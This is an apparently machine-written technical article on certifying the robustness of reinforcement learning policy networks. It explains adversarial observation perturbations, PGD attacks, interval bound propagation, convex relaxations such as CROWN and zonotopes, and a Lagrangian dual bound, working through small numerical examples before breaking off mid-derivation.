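# Verifying the robustness of reinforcement learning policies with interval bounds and convex relaxations

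## What it means to verify a policy's robustness

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods for training an agent, a program that acts step by step in an environment and learns from numerical rewards which actions work well. In most current systems, a neural network takes in an observation, such as a camera image or a set of sensor readings, and outputs an action or a score for each available action. A change to the observation that is too small for a person to notice, or well within a sensor's ordinary error, can switch the output from a good action to a harmful one. Verifying a network's robustness means proving that no change within a stated range has this effect, which testing cannot do because it tries only some of the changes in that range.

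### Agents, rewards and networks

The state of an environment is everything about it that matters for what happens next. An observation is the information about the state that the agent receives. At each time step, the agent receives an observation and selects an action using its policy, the rule that maps observations to actions. The environment then moves to a new state and gives the agent a reward. If observations reveal the full state, the problem is a Markov decision process. Often they reveal only part of it. In an example from the overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an agent in a maze sees only what is in front of it, so a picture of a door could come from many places.

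The agent aims for a high return, which is the discounted sum of its future rewards, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 adds 0.86 to the return if it arrives after 15 steps and 0.84 if it arrives after 17, so the agent benefits from earning rewards sooner. With γ = 0, only the immediate reward counts. The value of a state under a policy is the expected return from that state when the agent follows the policy. An episode is one run from a starting state to a terminal state.

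One way to get a policy from a neural network is to have the network estimate returns. Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013) did this for seven video games in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, with a system they named DQN, for deep Q-network. The quantity Q(s, a) is the expected return if the agent takes action a in state s and plays optimally afterwards. It obeys the Bellman equation, Q(s, a) = E[r + γ · max Q(s′, a′)], where s′ is the next state and the maximum is over the next action a′. Training moves the network's estimate of the left side towards its own earlier estimate of the right side. The network, of a type called a Q-network, took as input the last four frames of the game, shrunk to 84 by 84 grey pixels. It had one output for each valid action, of which there were 4 to 18 depending on the game. Apart from some random exploration, the agent took the action with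 the highest output.

A Q-network needs a short list of actions to compare. A policy network is more practical when an action can take any value in a range, such as the torque on a robot's joint, because it outputs the action itself or the parameters of a probability distribution over actions. A common training method is proximal policy optimization (PPO), which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*. PPO alternates between collecting experience with the current policy and using that experience to improve a surrogate objective by gradient ascent. For continuous actions, the network usually outputs the mean of a normal distribution from which the agent samples its action. Deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG) instead trains a network to output the action itself, along with a Q-network that scores that action.

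The choice of reinforcement learning algorithm matters little for verification after training, because each of these networks is then an ordinary function f from an observation x to a vector of outputs z = f(x). Any tool that can analyze such functions applies.

### What the adversary may change

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020) formalized the threat in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*. When the environment is in state s, an adversary replaces the agent's observation with ν(s), and the agent chooses its action from ν(s). The reward and the next state still depend on the true state s and the action. In their example, a car plans its route from GPS coordinates. If the coordinates are slightly off, a route that is sensible from the reported position can lead the car into a wall from its true position.

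The adversary stands for the worst error that the sensor could make, whether or not anyone is attacking the car. Ordinary models of noise instead assume that errors follow a probability distribution, and a policy may do well on average under that distribution while failing badly on rare draws. Some other work on robust reinforcement learning varies the environment itself, for example the mass or length of a robot's parts, and some adds an opponent who acts in the world, but in those settings the agent still observes the true state.

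Zhang and colleagues built a toy environment with three states in which the policy that is best without an adversary earns no reward once an adversary makes one state look like another. A policy that acts at random ignores its observations, so the adversary cannot affect its actions and it still earns some reward. A policy's score in clean conditions is therefore a poor guide to its score under perturbation.

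The problem would be trivial if the adversary could show the agent anything, so the adversary must choose from a perturbation set. Unless stated otherwise, this set is a box of radius ε centred on the original observation, which contains every observation that differs from the original by at most ε in each coordinate. DQN's input has 84 × 84 × 4 = 28,224 coordinates. With pixel brightness on a scale from 0 to 1, a radius of ε = 1/255 lets each pixel get lighter or darker by up to one grey level, independently of the others. The box simplifies the mathematics but only roughly models real sensor errors. It includes speckled images that no camera would produce, but excludes an image shifted sideways by one pixel, because the shift changes the brightness at sharp edges by far more than ε.

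### From a question to a maximisation problem

A specification is the property to prove for every input in the set. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, write it as a linear inequality on the network's outputs:

cᵀz + d ≤ 0 for every x in the perturbation set,

where z = f(x), c is a list of weights (one per output) and d is a number. Suppose a Q-network prefers action a on the original observation, and b is a rival. Put +1 in c at the position of b, −1 at the position of a and 0 elsewhere, and set d = 0. The inequality then reads z_b − z_a ≤ 0: the rival never overtakes the chosen action. The difference the other way round, z_a − z_b, is the margin. With 18 actions there are 17 rivals and so 17 inequalities, and the choice is safe while every margin is positive. For a continuous action, two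 inequalities per output can express that the output stays between a lower and an upper tolerance.

Linear inequalities on a network's outputs can also express some nonlinear requirements if the network is given an extra layer. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) describes a robot that steers by lidar, a laser range sensor, and can go forward, left or right. When an obstacle is straight ahead, the policy must never choose forward, so the larger of the left and right scores has to exceed the forward score for all readings within the sensor's error. A maximum is not linear, but *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (Liu, Strong and colleagues, 2020) notes that max(u, v) equals ReLU(u − v) + v, where ReLU turns negative numbers into zero and leaves others unchanged. One can append this formula to the network as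 the extra layer and state a linear inequality on the result.

The input set can also be large. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) studies 45 networks from a prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The networks take the speed and course of the aircraft and of an intruder as inputs, and output an advisory to turn or to carry on. Katz and colleagues proved, among other properties, that the advisory is always "clear of conflict" when the intruder is far enough away, a condition that covers a large region of possible encounters. They also proved that small perturbations of certain inputs leave the advisory unchanged.

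We can verify a specification by looking for the input that comes closest to breaking it. This is an optimisation problem in which we maximise cᵀf(x) + d over all x in the perturbation set. The maximum is the largest violation. If it is below zero, the specification holds everywhere in the set. If it is above zero, the input that attains it is a counterexample. When the specification compares two actions, the largest violation is the smallest margin between them with its sign reversed.

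### Attacks and proofs

A projected gradient descent (PGD) attack approaches this problem with little computation. It starts at some point in the perturbation set and computes the direction in which the violation, or a loss that rises with it, grows fastest. It takes a small step in that direction, moves back to the nearest point of the set if the step has left it, and repeats. Attackers usually run it from several random starting points. A successful attack disproves robustness by producing an observation on which the network fails. Such an observation may still exist when the attack fails, because the search can stall at a low local maximum or in a region where the objective is flat.

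A gradient-based attack can easily stall, as a small example shows. Suppose an observation has two coordinates, each of which may move by up to 1 from its original value of 0, and the violation is 2 · ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1.7) − 0.5. The specification holds at the original point, where the violation is −0.5, but fails at the corner (1, 1), where it is +0.1. The function is flat wherever x₁ + x₂ is below 1.7, which is about 99% of the square, so an attack that starts there has zero gradient and never moves. Ten random restarts will all land in this flat region about 90% of the time.

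Attacks can also miss faults in real networks. Gowal and colleagues show a handwritten "eight" on which a small image classifier appeared robust at ε = 0.1, because it still labelled the image an "eight" under the worst perturbation found by 200 PGD steps with 10 random restarts. An exhaustive search of the same perturbation set then found an image that the classifier labelled a "two".

In Liu and colleagues' definition, a verifier returns one of three results: "holds", "violated", or "unknown". A verifier is sound if the property holds whenever the verifier returns "holds". It is complete if, given enough time, it decides every specification correctly, without returning "unknown". PGD only searches for violations and can never return "holds", so it cannot serve as a verifier.

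Many verifiers give up completeness to gain speed. They compute a set that is certain to contain every output the network can produce, but is larger and simpler than the exact set of those outputs. Interval bounds and convex relaxations are ways of computing such a set. If the whole larger set satisfies the specification, so does the network. If part of it does not, the result is "unknown", because the network may never produce the outputs that violate the specification. Gowal and colleagues note that such methods are also fast enough to run inside the training loop, so one can train a network to be easy to verify.

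### Why exact verification is hard

Complete verification takes a lot of computation because of the ReLU units. Each unit is either on and passes its input through, or off and outputs zero. Once every unit's state is fixed, the network is a linear function, and a linear program (the maximisation of a linear function under linear constraints) quickly finds the largest violation. But n units allow up to 2ⁿ combinations of states. Each ACAS Xu network has 300 ReLUs, so there are up to about 2 × 10⁹⁰ cases.

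No algorithm can avoid this obstacle in general unless every problem in the class NP has a fast algorithm. NP contains the problems whose solutions can be checked quickly, and a problem is NP-hard if a fast algorithm for it would yield one for every problem in NP. Katz and colleagues argued that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete, meaning that it is both NP-hard and in NP. In *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks*, Sälzer and Lange (2022) found and repaired gaps in the argument, and showed that the problem is NP-hard even for networks with one hidden layer and a single output.

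Their construction encodes 3SAT, a standard NP-hard puzzle. It gives a list of clauses such as "A or B or not C" and asks whether some assignment of true and false satisfies them all. Let each of n variables be an input xᵢ between 0 and 1. This is a perturbation set of radius ½ around the point where every coordinate is ½. The network's output adds up two kinds of terms:

- For every variable it adds ReLU(½ − xᵢ) + ReLU(xᵢ − ½), the distance of xᵢ from ½. This is at most ½, and it reaches ½ only when xᵢ is exactly 0 or 1, that is, false or true.
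- For every clause it subtracts a penalty. For "A or B or not C" the penalty is ReLU(1 − x_A − x_B − (1 − x_C)), which is 1 if the assignment makes all three parts false and 0 if it makes at least one of them true.

The output therefore cannot exceed n/2, and it reaches n/2 exactly when some assignment satisfies every clause. An algorithm that could compute the maximum of any small ReLU network over a box could also solve 3SAT.

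Verification remains hard even when the network's shape is restricted. In *Iterated Narrow Networks*, Bournez, Cohen and Wurm (2026) proved that it stays NP-complete for ReLU networks only four units wide, and that it becomes undecidable if the network feeds its output back into itself with no limit on the number of rounds. Sälzer and Lange show that verification takes only polynomial time if the number of ReLUs has a fixed cap. NP-hardness also concerns only the worst case. Katz and colleagues found that their solver could finish on the ACAS Xu networks because it could ignore many of the ReLUs.

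### Attacked, true and certified performance

Since the exact answer is often out of reach, practical work traps it between two numbers. Take the smallest margin that any observation in the perturbation set can produce. An attack exhibits one particular observation from the set, so the margin it finds cannot be lower than the smallest one. A sound verifier computes a number that the smallest margin cannot fall below. Hence

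attacked margin ≥ true worst-case margin ≥ certified margin.

An action is safe if its certified margin is positive and unsafe if its attacked margin is negative, since the attack is then a counterexample. If the attacked margin is positive but the certified margin is negative, the action's safety is unknown until someone finds a better attack or a tighter bound.

For error rates the inequalities reverse, because a higher error is worse. Gowal and colleagues tested one of their networks on 10,000 handwritten digits at ε = 0.1. It misclassified 1.06% of them without any perturbation and 2.11% under PGD. The verified error, which is the share of digits with no proof of a correct answer, was 2.23%. The true worst-case error lies between 2.11% and 2.23%. The gap is 12 digits for which PGD found no perturbation that caused an error and the verifier produced no proof, either because it found a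 perturbation that PGD missed or because it ran out of time.

The same order holds for an agent's return over an episode. The worst-case return is the lowest expected return that an allowed sequence of perturbations can cause. The expected return under any particular attack is at least this value, which is itself at least any sound certified lower bound. A certified bound on return is harder to obtain than a bound on one margin, because a changed action also changes the states and observations that follow.

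## Interval bound propagation

Interval bound propagation (IBP) is about the simplest way to compute a certified margin. It replaces each input and computed value in the network with an interval that must contain it. The perturbation set gives an interval for each coordinate of the observation, and a few rules propagate these intervals layer by layer to the outputs.

*The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks* (Mirman, Baader and Vechev, 2021) traces the method to interval arithmetic and abstract interpretation. Ramon Moore set out interval arithmetic in a 1966 book as a way to track rounding and measurement errors. A computer carries a lower and an upper limit through a calculation, and the true result must lie between them. Abstract interpretation is a theory of program analysis that Patrick and Radhia Cousot published in 1977. It runs a program on a description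 of a set of inputs, such as a box, and each step must produce a description that covers every value the program could reach. Timon Gehr and colleagues brought abstract interpretation to neural networks in 2018.

### Intervals through a layer

Suppose the inputs to a layer lie in a box, with input j between a lower limit lⱼ and an upper limit uⱼ. The interval for input j has centre μⱼ = (lⱼ + uⱼ)/2 and radius rⱼ = (uⱼ − lⱼ)/2. At the first layer, the centre of the box is the original observation and every radius is ε.

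An affine layer computes Wz + b, where W is a matrix of weights and b a vector of constants. Fully connected and convolutional layers both have this form. Write the input as μ + δ, where each δⱼ lies between −rⱼ and rⱼ. Output i is then (Wμ + b)ᵢ plus the sum of Wᵢⱼδⱼ over all j. This sum is largest when every δⱼ has size rⱼ and the same sign as its weight, which makes it the sum of |Wᵢⱼ|rⱼ. It is smallest when every sign is reversed. The new centre and radius are therefore

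μ′ = Wμ + b and r′ = |W|r,

where |W| is the matrix W with every entry replaced by its absolute value.

Activation functions act on each neuron separately. If the function σ never decreases, as with ReLU and tanh, the interval [l, u] becomes [σ(l), σ(u)]. A ReLU leaves an interval of positive numbers unchanged and turns an interval of negative numbers into [0, 0]. If the interval contains both, the unit is an unstable ReLU and the result is [0, u]. This can move the centre. For example, [−0.3, 0.7] is centred at 0.2 and becomes [0, 0.7], which is centred at 0.35, although ReLU(0.2) is 0.2. Some activation functions, such as GELU, fall before they rise. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) point out in *Floating-Point Neural Networks Are Provably Robust Universal Approximators* that the interval is still quick to compute for any function with finitely many rising and falling pieces.

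Each rule gives the tightest possible interval for a single neuron when its inputs can be anywhere in the box. IBP is sound because no rule discards a reachable value, so the final box contains every output the network can produce on the perturbation set.

An ordinary forward pass multiplies each weight matrix by one vector. IBP multiplies W by the centres and |W| by the radii, so it takes about as much computation as two forward passes, regardless of ε or the number of unstable ReLUs. Carrying the two end points through an affine layer directly would take four multiplications, so Gowal and colleagues use centres and radii for affine layers and end points for activations. When they trained a small digit classifier, one pass through the training data took 1.5 seconds without bounds and 3.5 seconds with them.

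### From output intervals to a margin

Subtracting the upper bound on the rival action's score from the lower bound on the chosen action's score gives a lower bound on the margin. This bound can be loose because it treats the two scores as unrelated, although the network computes both from the same last hidden layer.

Gowal and colleagues avoid part of the loss by eliding the last layer, which means merging it with the specification. Let h be the vector of values in the last hidden layer, with centres μ and radii r, and let w_a and w_b be the weights from h to the scores of actions a and b. The margin is (w_a − w_b)·h plus a constant k, the difference of the two scores' constants. This is itself an affine function of h, so the affine rule applies to it directly:

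margin ≥ (w_a − w_b)·μ + k − |w_a − w_b|·r.

Bounding the two actions' outputs separately would subtract (|w_a| + |w_b|)·r, which is never less than the |w_a − w_b|·r subtracted when their difference is bounded directly, a technique called elision. Each hidden unit whose weights to the two actions have the same sign improves the bound by twice the smaller weight's magnitude times the unit's radius, while units whose weights have opposite signs leave it unchanged. Each rival action needs its own bound, but all the bounds start from the same hidden box, so the extra work is small. In networks that Gowal and colleagues trained with these bounds, elision gave a small but consistent improvement in verified accuracy, especially when the network was small.

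### A worked example with two actions

Take a Q-network that observes two numbers, s₁ and s₂, and scores two actions, A and B:

- h₁ = ReLU(s₁ + s₂) and h₂ = ReLU(s₁ − s₂)
- Q_A = 2h₁ + h₂ and Q_B = h₁ + 1.5

At the observation (1, 0), the agent picks action A with a margin of 0.5. The table shows how the intervals propagate through the network for ε = 0.2.

| Quantity | Value at (1, 0) | Centre and radius | Interval |
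|---|---|---|---|
| s₁ | 1 | 1 ± 0.2 | [0.8, 1.2] |
| s₂ | 0 | 0 ± 0.2 | [−0.2, 0.2] |
| s₁ + s₂ | 1 | 1 ± 0.4 | [0.6, 1.4] |
| s₁ − s₂ | 1 | 1 ± 0.4 | [0.6, 1.4] |
| h₁ and h₂ | 1 | 1 ± 0.4 | [0.6, 1.4] |
| Q_A | 3 | 3 ± 1.2 | [1.8, 4.2] |
| Q_B | 2.5 | 2.5 ± 0.4 | [2.1, 2.9] |

The separate output intervals overlap. In the worst case they allow, A scores 1.8 and B scores 2.9, so the certified margin is −1.1. With elision, the margin is h₁ + h₂ − 1.5, which is at least 0.6 + 0.6 − 1.5 = −0.3. Both lower bounds are negative, so neither certifies action A.

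Action A is nevertheless safe. Both ReLUs stay active throughout the perturbation set, so s₂ cancels in the sum h₁ + h₂ = (s₁ + s₂) + (s₁ − s₂) = 2s₁, and the margin is 2s₁ − 1.5. Its smallest value is +0.1, at s₁ = 0.8.

For a general ε, the same steps give a certified margin of 0.5 − 8ε with separate intervals and 0.5 − 4ε with elision, while the true worst-case margin is 0.5 − 2ε. All three formulas hold up to ε = 0.5, where the ReLUs start to switch off. Separate intervals certify action A up to a radius of 0.0625 and elision certifies it up to 0.125, while the true limit is 0.25.

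### Where the looseness comes from

Every rule is exact for its own layer, so the error must arise between layers. With separate intervals, the worst case requires h₁ to be 0.6 in Q_A and 1.4 in Q_B. Elision rules this out because h₁ then appears only once. But the bound of −0.3 requires h₁ and h₂ to be 0.6 at the same time, and no observation in the set gives both, since h₁ is 0.6 only at (0.8, −0.2) and h₂ is 0.6 only at (0.8, 0.2).

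The intervals record how far each hidden unit can move, but not that h₁ and h₂ depend on the same inputs. On a graph of h₁ against h₂, the reachable values form a diamond with corners at (0.6, 1), (1, 0.6), (1.4, 1) and (1, 1.4). The intervals describe the square around it, which has twice the area, and their worst case is a corner of that square, which can't be reached. Linear bound propagation expresses the margin in terms of s₁ and s₂, and gets the exact answer of 0.1 for this network.

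This is known as the dependency problem in interval analysis, and *Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis* (2026) uses the same term for controllers. Baader, Mirman and Vechev (2019) give a simple example in *Universal Approximation with Certified Networks*: for x in [0, 1], the interval for x − x is [−1, 1], because the rules treat the two copies of x as if they could differ. *Quadratic Characterizations for Reachability Analysis of Neural Networks* (2026) uses the term "wrapping effect" for the growing loss of precision that this causes in boxes over many layers.

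For small ε, summing over paths through the network predicts exactly how much the IBP bound on the margin falls. Each path runs from an input to the margin, and its weight is the product of the network weights along it, or zero if it passes through an inactive ReLU. Per unit of ε, the bound falls by the sum of the absolute values of all path weights. *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts* (2026) states this rule in general form, and it goes back to classical interval theory. The true margin falls by less when paths from the same input cancel, because its change depends on the absolute value of their summed weights.

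In the example, s₁ has paths of weight 2 and 1 through Q_A and −1 through Q_B, and s₂ has paths of weight 2, −1 and −1. With separate intervals, the loss is the sum of the absolute values of these weights, 4 + 4 = 8. Elision merges the two paths through h₁, which leaves weights of 1 and 1 for s₁ and 1 and −1 for s₂, so the loss falls to 4. With full cancellation, s₁ contributes 2 and s₂ contributes 0, so the loss is 2.

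### Width and depth

Large networks have enormous numbers of paths, and IBP misses most of the cancellation between them. Mao, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation*, calculated how much this loosens the bounds, starting with networks that have no activation functions. For two layers with weights W₁ and W₂, the exact output radii come from the matrix |W₂W₁| and the IBP radii from |W₂||W₁|. They call the exact radius divided by the IBP radius the tightness, which is 1 when IBP is exact and close to 0 when its bounds are very loose. In the example, the tightness is ½ with elision and ¼ without.

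Suppose the weights are drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean zero, as they often are before training. Each input is connected to each output by n paths, one through each hidden unit. A sum of n random terms with mixed signs typically has a size proportional to √n, but the sum of their absolute values grows in proportion to n. The tightness therefore falls like 1/√n as n increases. Mao and colleagues' formula gives a tightness of about 0.16 for 64 hidden units and 0.056 for 500.

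Depth loosens the bounds more than width does, because the losses in tightness multiply across layers. Their upper bound on the tightness raises the two-layer value to the power of half the number of layers, rounded down. With six layers and at least 500 units in each hidden layer, the bound is 0.056³, so the average IBP interval is more than 5,000 times too wide. In their experiments with randomly initialised ReLU networks, the constants were different, but tightness also fell polynomially with width and exponentially with depth.

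Neither ordinary training nor training against attacks fixes this. Around any one observation, a ReLU network is linear as long as no unit switches on or off, so Mao and colleagues could measure tightness there too. They trained a four-layer classifier of small colour photographs against PGD attacks, and its tightness was 0.001 with a training radius of 2/255 and 0.007 with a radius of 8/255. IBP therefore overestimated the spread of the outputs by factors of about 1,000 and 140, respectively. Such a network may well be robust, but IBP is unlikely to prove it. When the training loss used interval bounds, the same architecture reached a tightness of 0.80 and 0.98 at these radii.

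High tightness restricts a network's weights. IBP is exact on a two-layer linear network only if no two paths from the same input to the same output have opposite signs. In the example, s₁ meets this condition after elision and s₂ violates it. Non-negative weights always meet it, but they severely limit what a network can compute. Mao and colleagues showed that the condition is restrictive even when the weights have mixed signs. If a network has d inputs, d outputs and no zero weights, one can freely choose the sign of only 2d − 1 of the d² effects of inputs on outputs, or 19 out of 100 for d = 10.

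### What interval analysis can and cannot prove

Two networks can compute the same function and still get different interval bounds. For example, 1 − ReLU(x) + ReLU(x − 1) and ReLU(1 − ReLU(x)) both compute a ramp that is 1 for x ≤ 0, falls linearly to 0 at x = 1 and stays there. For x in [0, 2], the interval rules give [−1, 2] for the first formula. They give the exact range, [0, 1], for the second, because the outer ReLU removes the negative values. So when IBP fails to verify a policy network, it might still verify another network with the same behaviour.

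Baader, Mirman and Vechev proved that for any continuous function on a bounded, closed region and any tolerance δ > 0, some ReLU network approximates the function and has interval bounds within δ of the function's true range on every box in the region. Their proof cuts the function into horizontal slices of height δ/2 and builds a small network for each slice, whose interval never exceeds the slice's height. At most two slices add error to the lower bound and at most two to the upper bound, so each bound is within δ of its true value.

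The theorem is little practical help in building a policy. *Interval Universal Approximation for Neural Networks* (Wang, Albarghouthi and colleagues, 2020) extends it to most common activation functions, but the construction, like the original one, is exponentially large. The paper also shows that, under a standard assumption in complexity theory, no efficient construction can exist. If there were a quick way to convert any network into a version with precise intervals, a single run of IBP on that version would approximate the range of the original network, which is a harder problem than the NP-complete ones.

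Mirman, Baader and Vechev found a limit of IBP that larger networks cannot overcome. Their dataset has three points on a line: −2 and 2 should get a negative output, and 0 a positive one. Neighbouring points are 2 apart, so a perfect classifier would be robust at every radius below 1. The function 1 − |x| achieves this, and a network can compute it as 1 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x). Around 0, however, IBP's bounds allow both ReLUs to equal ε at once. The resulting lower bound on the output is 1 − 2ε, so IBP certifies only radii below ½.

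A better network can raise this figure, but no network can raise it to 1. Any network that is robust at every radius below 1 must output exactly 0 at −1 and at 1, where the regions meet. Mirman and colleagues proved that whenever a ReLU network has the same output at two points on a line, there is an interval strictly between them whose IBP bounds include that output. Some interval inside (−1, 1) therefore has bounds that include 0, so IBP cannot prove that the output is positive there. This is consistent with the earlier theorem, which allows an error of δ. For every radius below 1, IBP can certify some network at that radius, but it cannot certify any single network at all of them. The limit is stricter for networks with a single hidden layer. If the labels alternate along the line, IBP cannot certify any such network at radius α once there are ⌈2/α⌉ + 5 points, which is nine points for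 α = 0.5.

These proofs assume exact real numbers, whereas computers use floating-point numbers with a fixed number of digits. Since there are only finitely many floating-point inputs, the impossibility result no longer applies. Hwang and colleagues proved that for any robust floating-point classifier there is a floating-point network that makes the same predictions and that interval analysis can certify at the same radius, although training may never find it.

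Rounding can also make a certificate wrong. Classical interval arithmetic rounds lower limits down and upper limits up, so the interval contains the exact result. According to *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025), it also contains the network's floating-point output if the network adds its terms in the same order as the verifier, but the output can fall outside if the order differs, as it may on parallel hardware. A certified margin barely above zero is therefore somewhat suspect.

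Some of IBP's limits also apply to tighter convex relaxations. Baader, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations*, showed that every monotone piecewise linear function of one input can be computed by a network for which IBP is exact. IBP cannot be exact for |x|, but tighter convex relaxations can. With two inputs, no relaxation that treats each ReLU separately is exact for the maximum of x and y, whatever network computes it. Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2024), in *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification*, proved that relaxations of several ReLUs at once are also inexact on some networks.

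## Tighter convex relaxations and their cost

Interval bound propagation keeps a separate interval for each neuron and discards the dependencies between neurons. Tighter methods keep some of those dependencies by enclosing all the joint values of the inputs, hidden units and outputs in a convex set, which contains the line segment between any two of its points. A linear function such as the margin is easy to minimise over this set, and the minimum is a certified lower bound on the true margin.

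### The triangle relaxation

Affine layers are already linear, so only the activation functions need relaxing. Let y be the input of a ReLU and h its output, and suppose y lies between l and u. A stable ReLU is linear too, with h = y or h = 0. An unstable one, with l < 0 < u, always satisfies three inequalities:

- h ≥ 0
- h ≥ y
- h ≤ u(y − l)/(u − l)

On a graph of h against y, these enclose a triangle with corners at (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u). This triangle is the smallest convex set that contains the ReLU's graph. The interval rule allows the rectangle around it. For l = −0.2 and u = 2.2, the triangle has an area of 0.22 and the rectangle has an area of 5.28.

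Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, credit this relaxation to a 2017 paper by Rüdiger Ehlers. The relaxation turns the search for the smallest margin into a linear programme whose variables are the observation and the values of all neurons. The constraints are the limits of the perturbation set, the affine equations of each layer, the equation h = y or h = 0 for each stable ReLU, and the three inequalities for each unstable one.

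In the two-action example, action A beats action B by h₁ + h₂ − 1.5, with h₁ = ReLU(s₁ + s₂) and h₂ = ReLU(s₁ − s₂). At radius 0.2 around (1, 0) both ReLUs are active, so the programme needs no triangle relaxations and the margin simplifies to 2s₁ − 1.5. Its minimum is 0.1, which is the exact worst case and certifies action A, as interval bounds could not. The programme certifies action A at every radius below the true limit of 0.25.

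The linear programme needs lower and upper bounds, l and u, on every neuron's input in advance. Loose bounds widen the triangles and make stable ReLUs look unstable. Interval arithmetic computes bounds quickly, but they are loose. Solving two more linear programmes for every hidden neuron gives the tightest bounds this relaxation allows, but is slow for a large network.

### Linear bound propagation

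*Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (Zhang, Weng et al., 2018) introduced CROWN, which needs no solver. It keeps only one upper and one lower line for each ReLU. For an unstable ReLU, the upper line is the top edge of the triangle, and the lower line gives the bound h ≥ αy, where the slope α can be anything from 0 to 1. Every such slope is sound because αy is at most y when y is positive and at most 0 when y is negative.

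CROWN works backwards from the output:

1. Write the margin as a linear function of the last hidden layer, as in elision.
2. Replace each h in this function by a line in y. If the coefficient of h is positive, a lower bound on the margin needs the lower line. If it is negative, it needs the upper line. For a stable ReLU, substitute y or 0.
3. Replace each y by its affine formula in terms of the layer before, and collect terms.
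4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until only the observation x is left. The result has the form margin ≥ a·x + k, and it holds on the whole perturbation set.
5. Minimise the right-hand side over the box. If x₀ is the original observation, the minimum is a·x₀ + k − ε(|a₁| + |a₂| + …).

Only step 5 takes absolute values, after step 3 has added up the contributions of different paths through the network. Contributions with opposite signs can therefore cancel, whereas IBP takes absolute values at every layer.

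Step 2 needs l and u, so CROWN first runs the same procedure on every hidden neuron as if it were an output. For m layers of n neurons, the total work is proportional to m²n³. In Zhang and Weng's tests, a network with more than 10,000 neurons took about a minute on one processor core. CROWN also handles tanh and sigmoid units, bounding each above and below with lines that are tangents to the curve or chords between its end points.

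At radius 0.6 around (1, 0), both ReLUs in the example are unstable, with inputs between −0.2 and 2.2. Their coefficients in A's margin are positive, so only the lower lines affect the lower bound on the margin. With slope 1 for both lines, the margin is at least 2s₁ − 1.5, which is at least −0.7. With slope 0 for both, the bound is −1.5, the same as IBP's. The bound of −0.7 is exact because both hidden units equal 0.4 at (0.4, 0), which gives a margin of −0.7 and makes action A unsafe at this radius.

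The slopes have to be chosen together, because a poor combination can give a worse bound than IBP. For example, if h₁ gets slope 1 and h₂ gets slope 0, the bound on the margin is s₁ + s₂ − 1.5, which falls to −1.7 at (0.4, −0.6).

CROWN sets α to 1 if u ≥ |l| and to 0 otherwise, which minimises the area between the lower line and the ReLU. An earlier method, Fast-Lin, gives the lower line the same slope as the upper one. Zhang and colleagues certified radii up to 26% larger with CROWN's rule than with Fast-Lin. But the smallest area does not always give the best margin. In the example, a common slope α gives a bound of 2α(1 − ε) − 1.5 for any radius above 0.5, so slope 1 is best up to ε = 1 and slope 0 is best beyond it. At ε = 1.5 the inputs of the ReLUs range from −2 to 4, so CROWN's rule still sets the slope to 1, which gives a bound of −2.5. Slope 0 gives −1.5, which is the true minimum.

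In *Fast and Complete*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) therefore made the slopes adjustable, a method now known as α-CROWN. The method computes the bound, moves all the slopes along its gradient, clips them to between 0 and 1, and repeats. In the example, the gradient for a shared slope is 2(1 − ε), so the slope rises to 1 when the radius ε is below 1 and falls to 0 when it is above 1. The bound is valid at every step, so the optimisation does not have to converge.

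If l and u are fixed for every neuron, the best slopes give exactly the optimum of the triangle programme. α-CROWN can give a tighter bound than that programme, because its gradient steps also tighten l and u in later layers, which depend on the slopes in earlier ones. The triangle programme has to keep l and u fixed, because making them variables would make the problem nonlinear. Xu and colleagues found that their method could be 10 to 100 times faster on a GPU than a linear programming solver.

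Zonotopes lead to similar bounds. Liu and colleagues define a zonotope as a centre plus a sum of fixed vectors, each multiplied by its own coefficient between −1 and 1. At radius 0.2 the example has s₁ = 1 + 0.2p and s₂ = 0.2q, where p and q are the coefficients. Then h₁ = 1 + 0.2p + 0.2q and h₂ = 1 + 0.2p − 0.2q. Both units share p and q, so q cancels in the sum and the margin is 0.5 + 0.4p, which is at least 0.1. An unstable ReLU adds a new coefficient for its relaxation error, so the description grows with depth. The usual zonotope relaxation also requires the upper and lower lines to have equal slopes. At radius 0.6 this slope is 2.2/2.4, or about 0.92, and the bound is −0.77, compared with −0.7 for CROWN. Star sets generalise zonotopes by allowing any linear constraints on the coefficients.

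### The Lagrangian dual

In *A Dual Approach to Scalable Verification of Deep Networks*, Dvijotham, Stanforth and colleagues (2018) obtain a bound by relaxing the equations that connect the layers rather than the activation functions.

One way to bound the margin from below is to multiply the difference between the two sides of each network equation by a number λ, called a multiplier, and add the results to the margin. When the network computes its outputs from an observation, the two sides are equal and the added terms are zero. The method then drops the equations and lets each value vary freely within its interval. This cannot raise the minimum, because all the real computations are still among the candidates. The new minimum is therefore a lower bound on the margin for any choice of multipliers, a fact called weak duality. Dvijotham and Stanforth's paper states this result for the largest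 violation, which has the opposite sign, so it computes upper bounds and minimises them.

Without the equations, the problem splits into a separate minimisation for each neuron. For a ReLU, it is enough to compare the values at l, 0 and u. In the example, let y₁ and y₂ be the inputs of the two ReLUs. With the same multiplier for both equations, the quantity to minimise is

ReLU(y₁) + ReLU(y₂) − 1.5 + λ(s₁ + s₂ − y₁) + λ(s₁ − s₂ − y₂).

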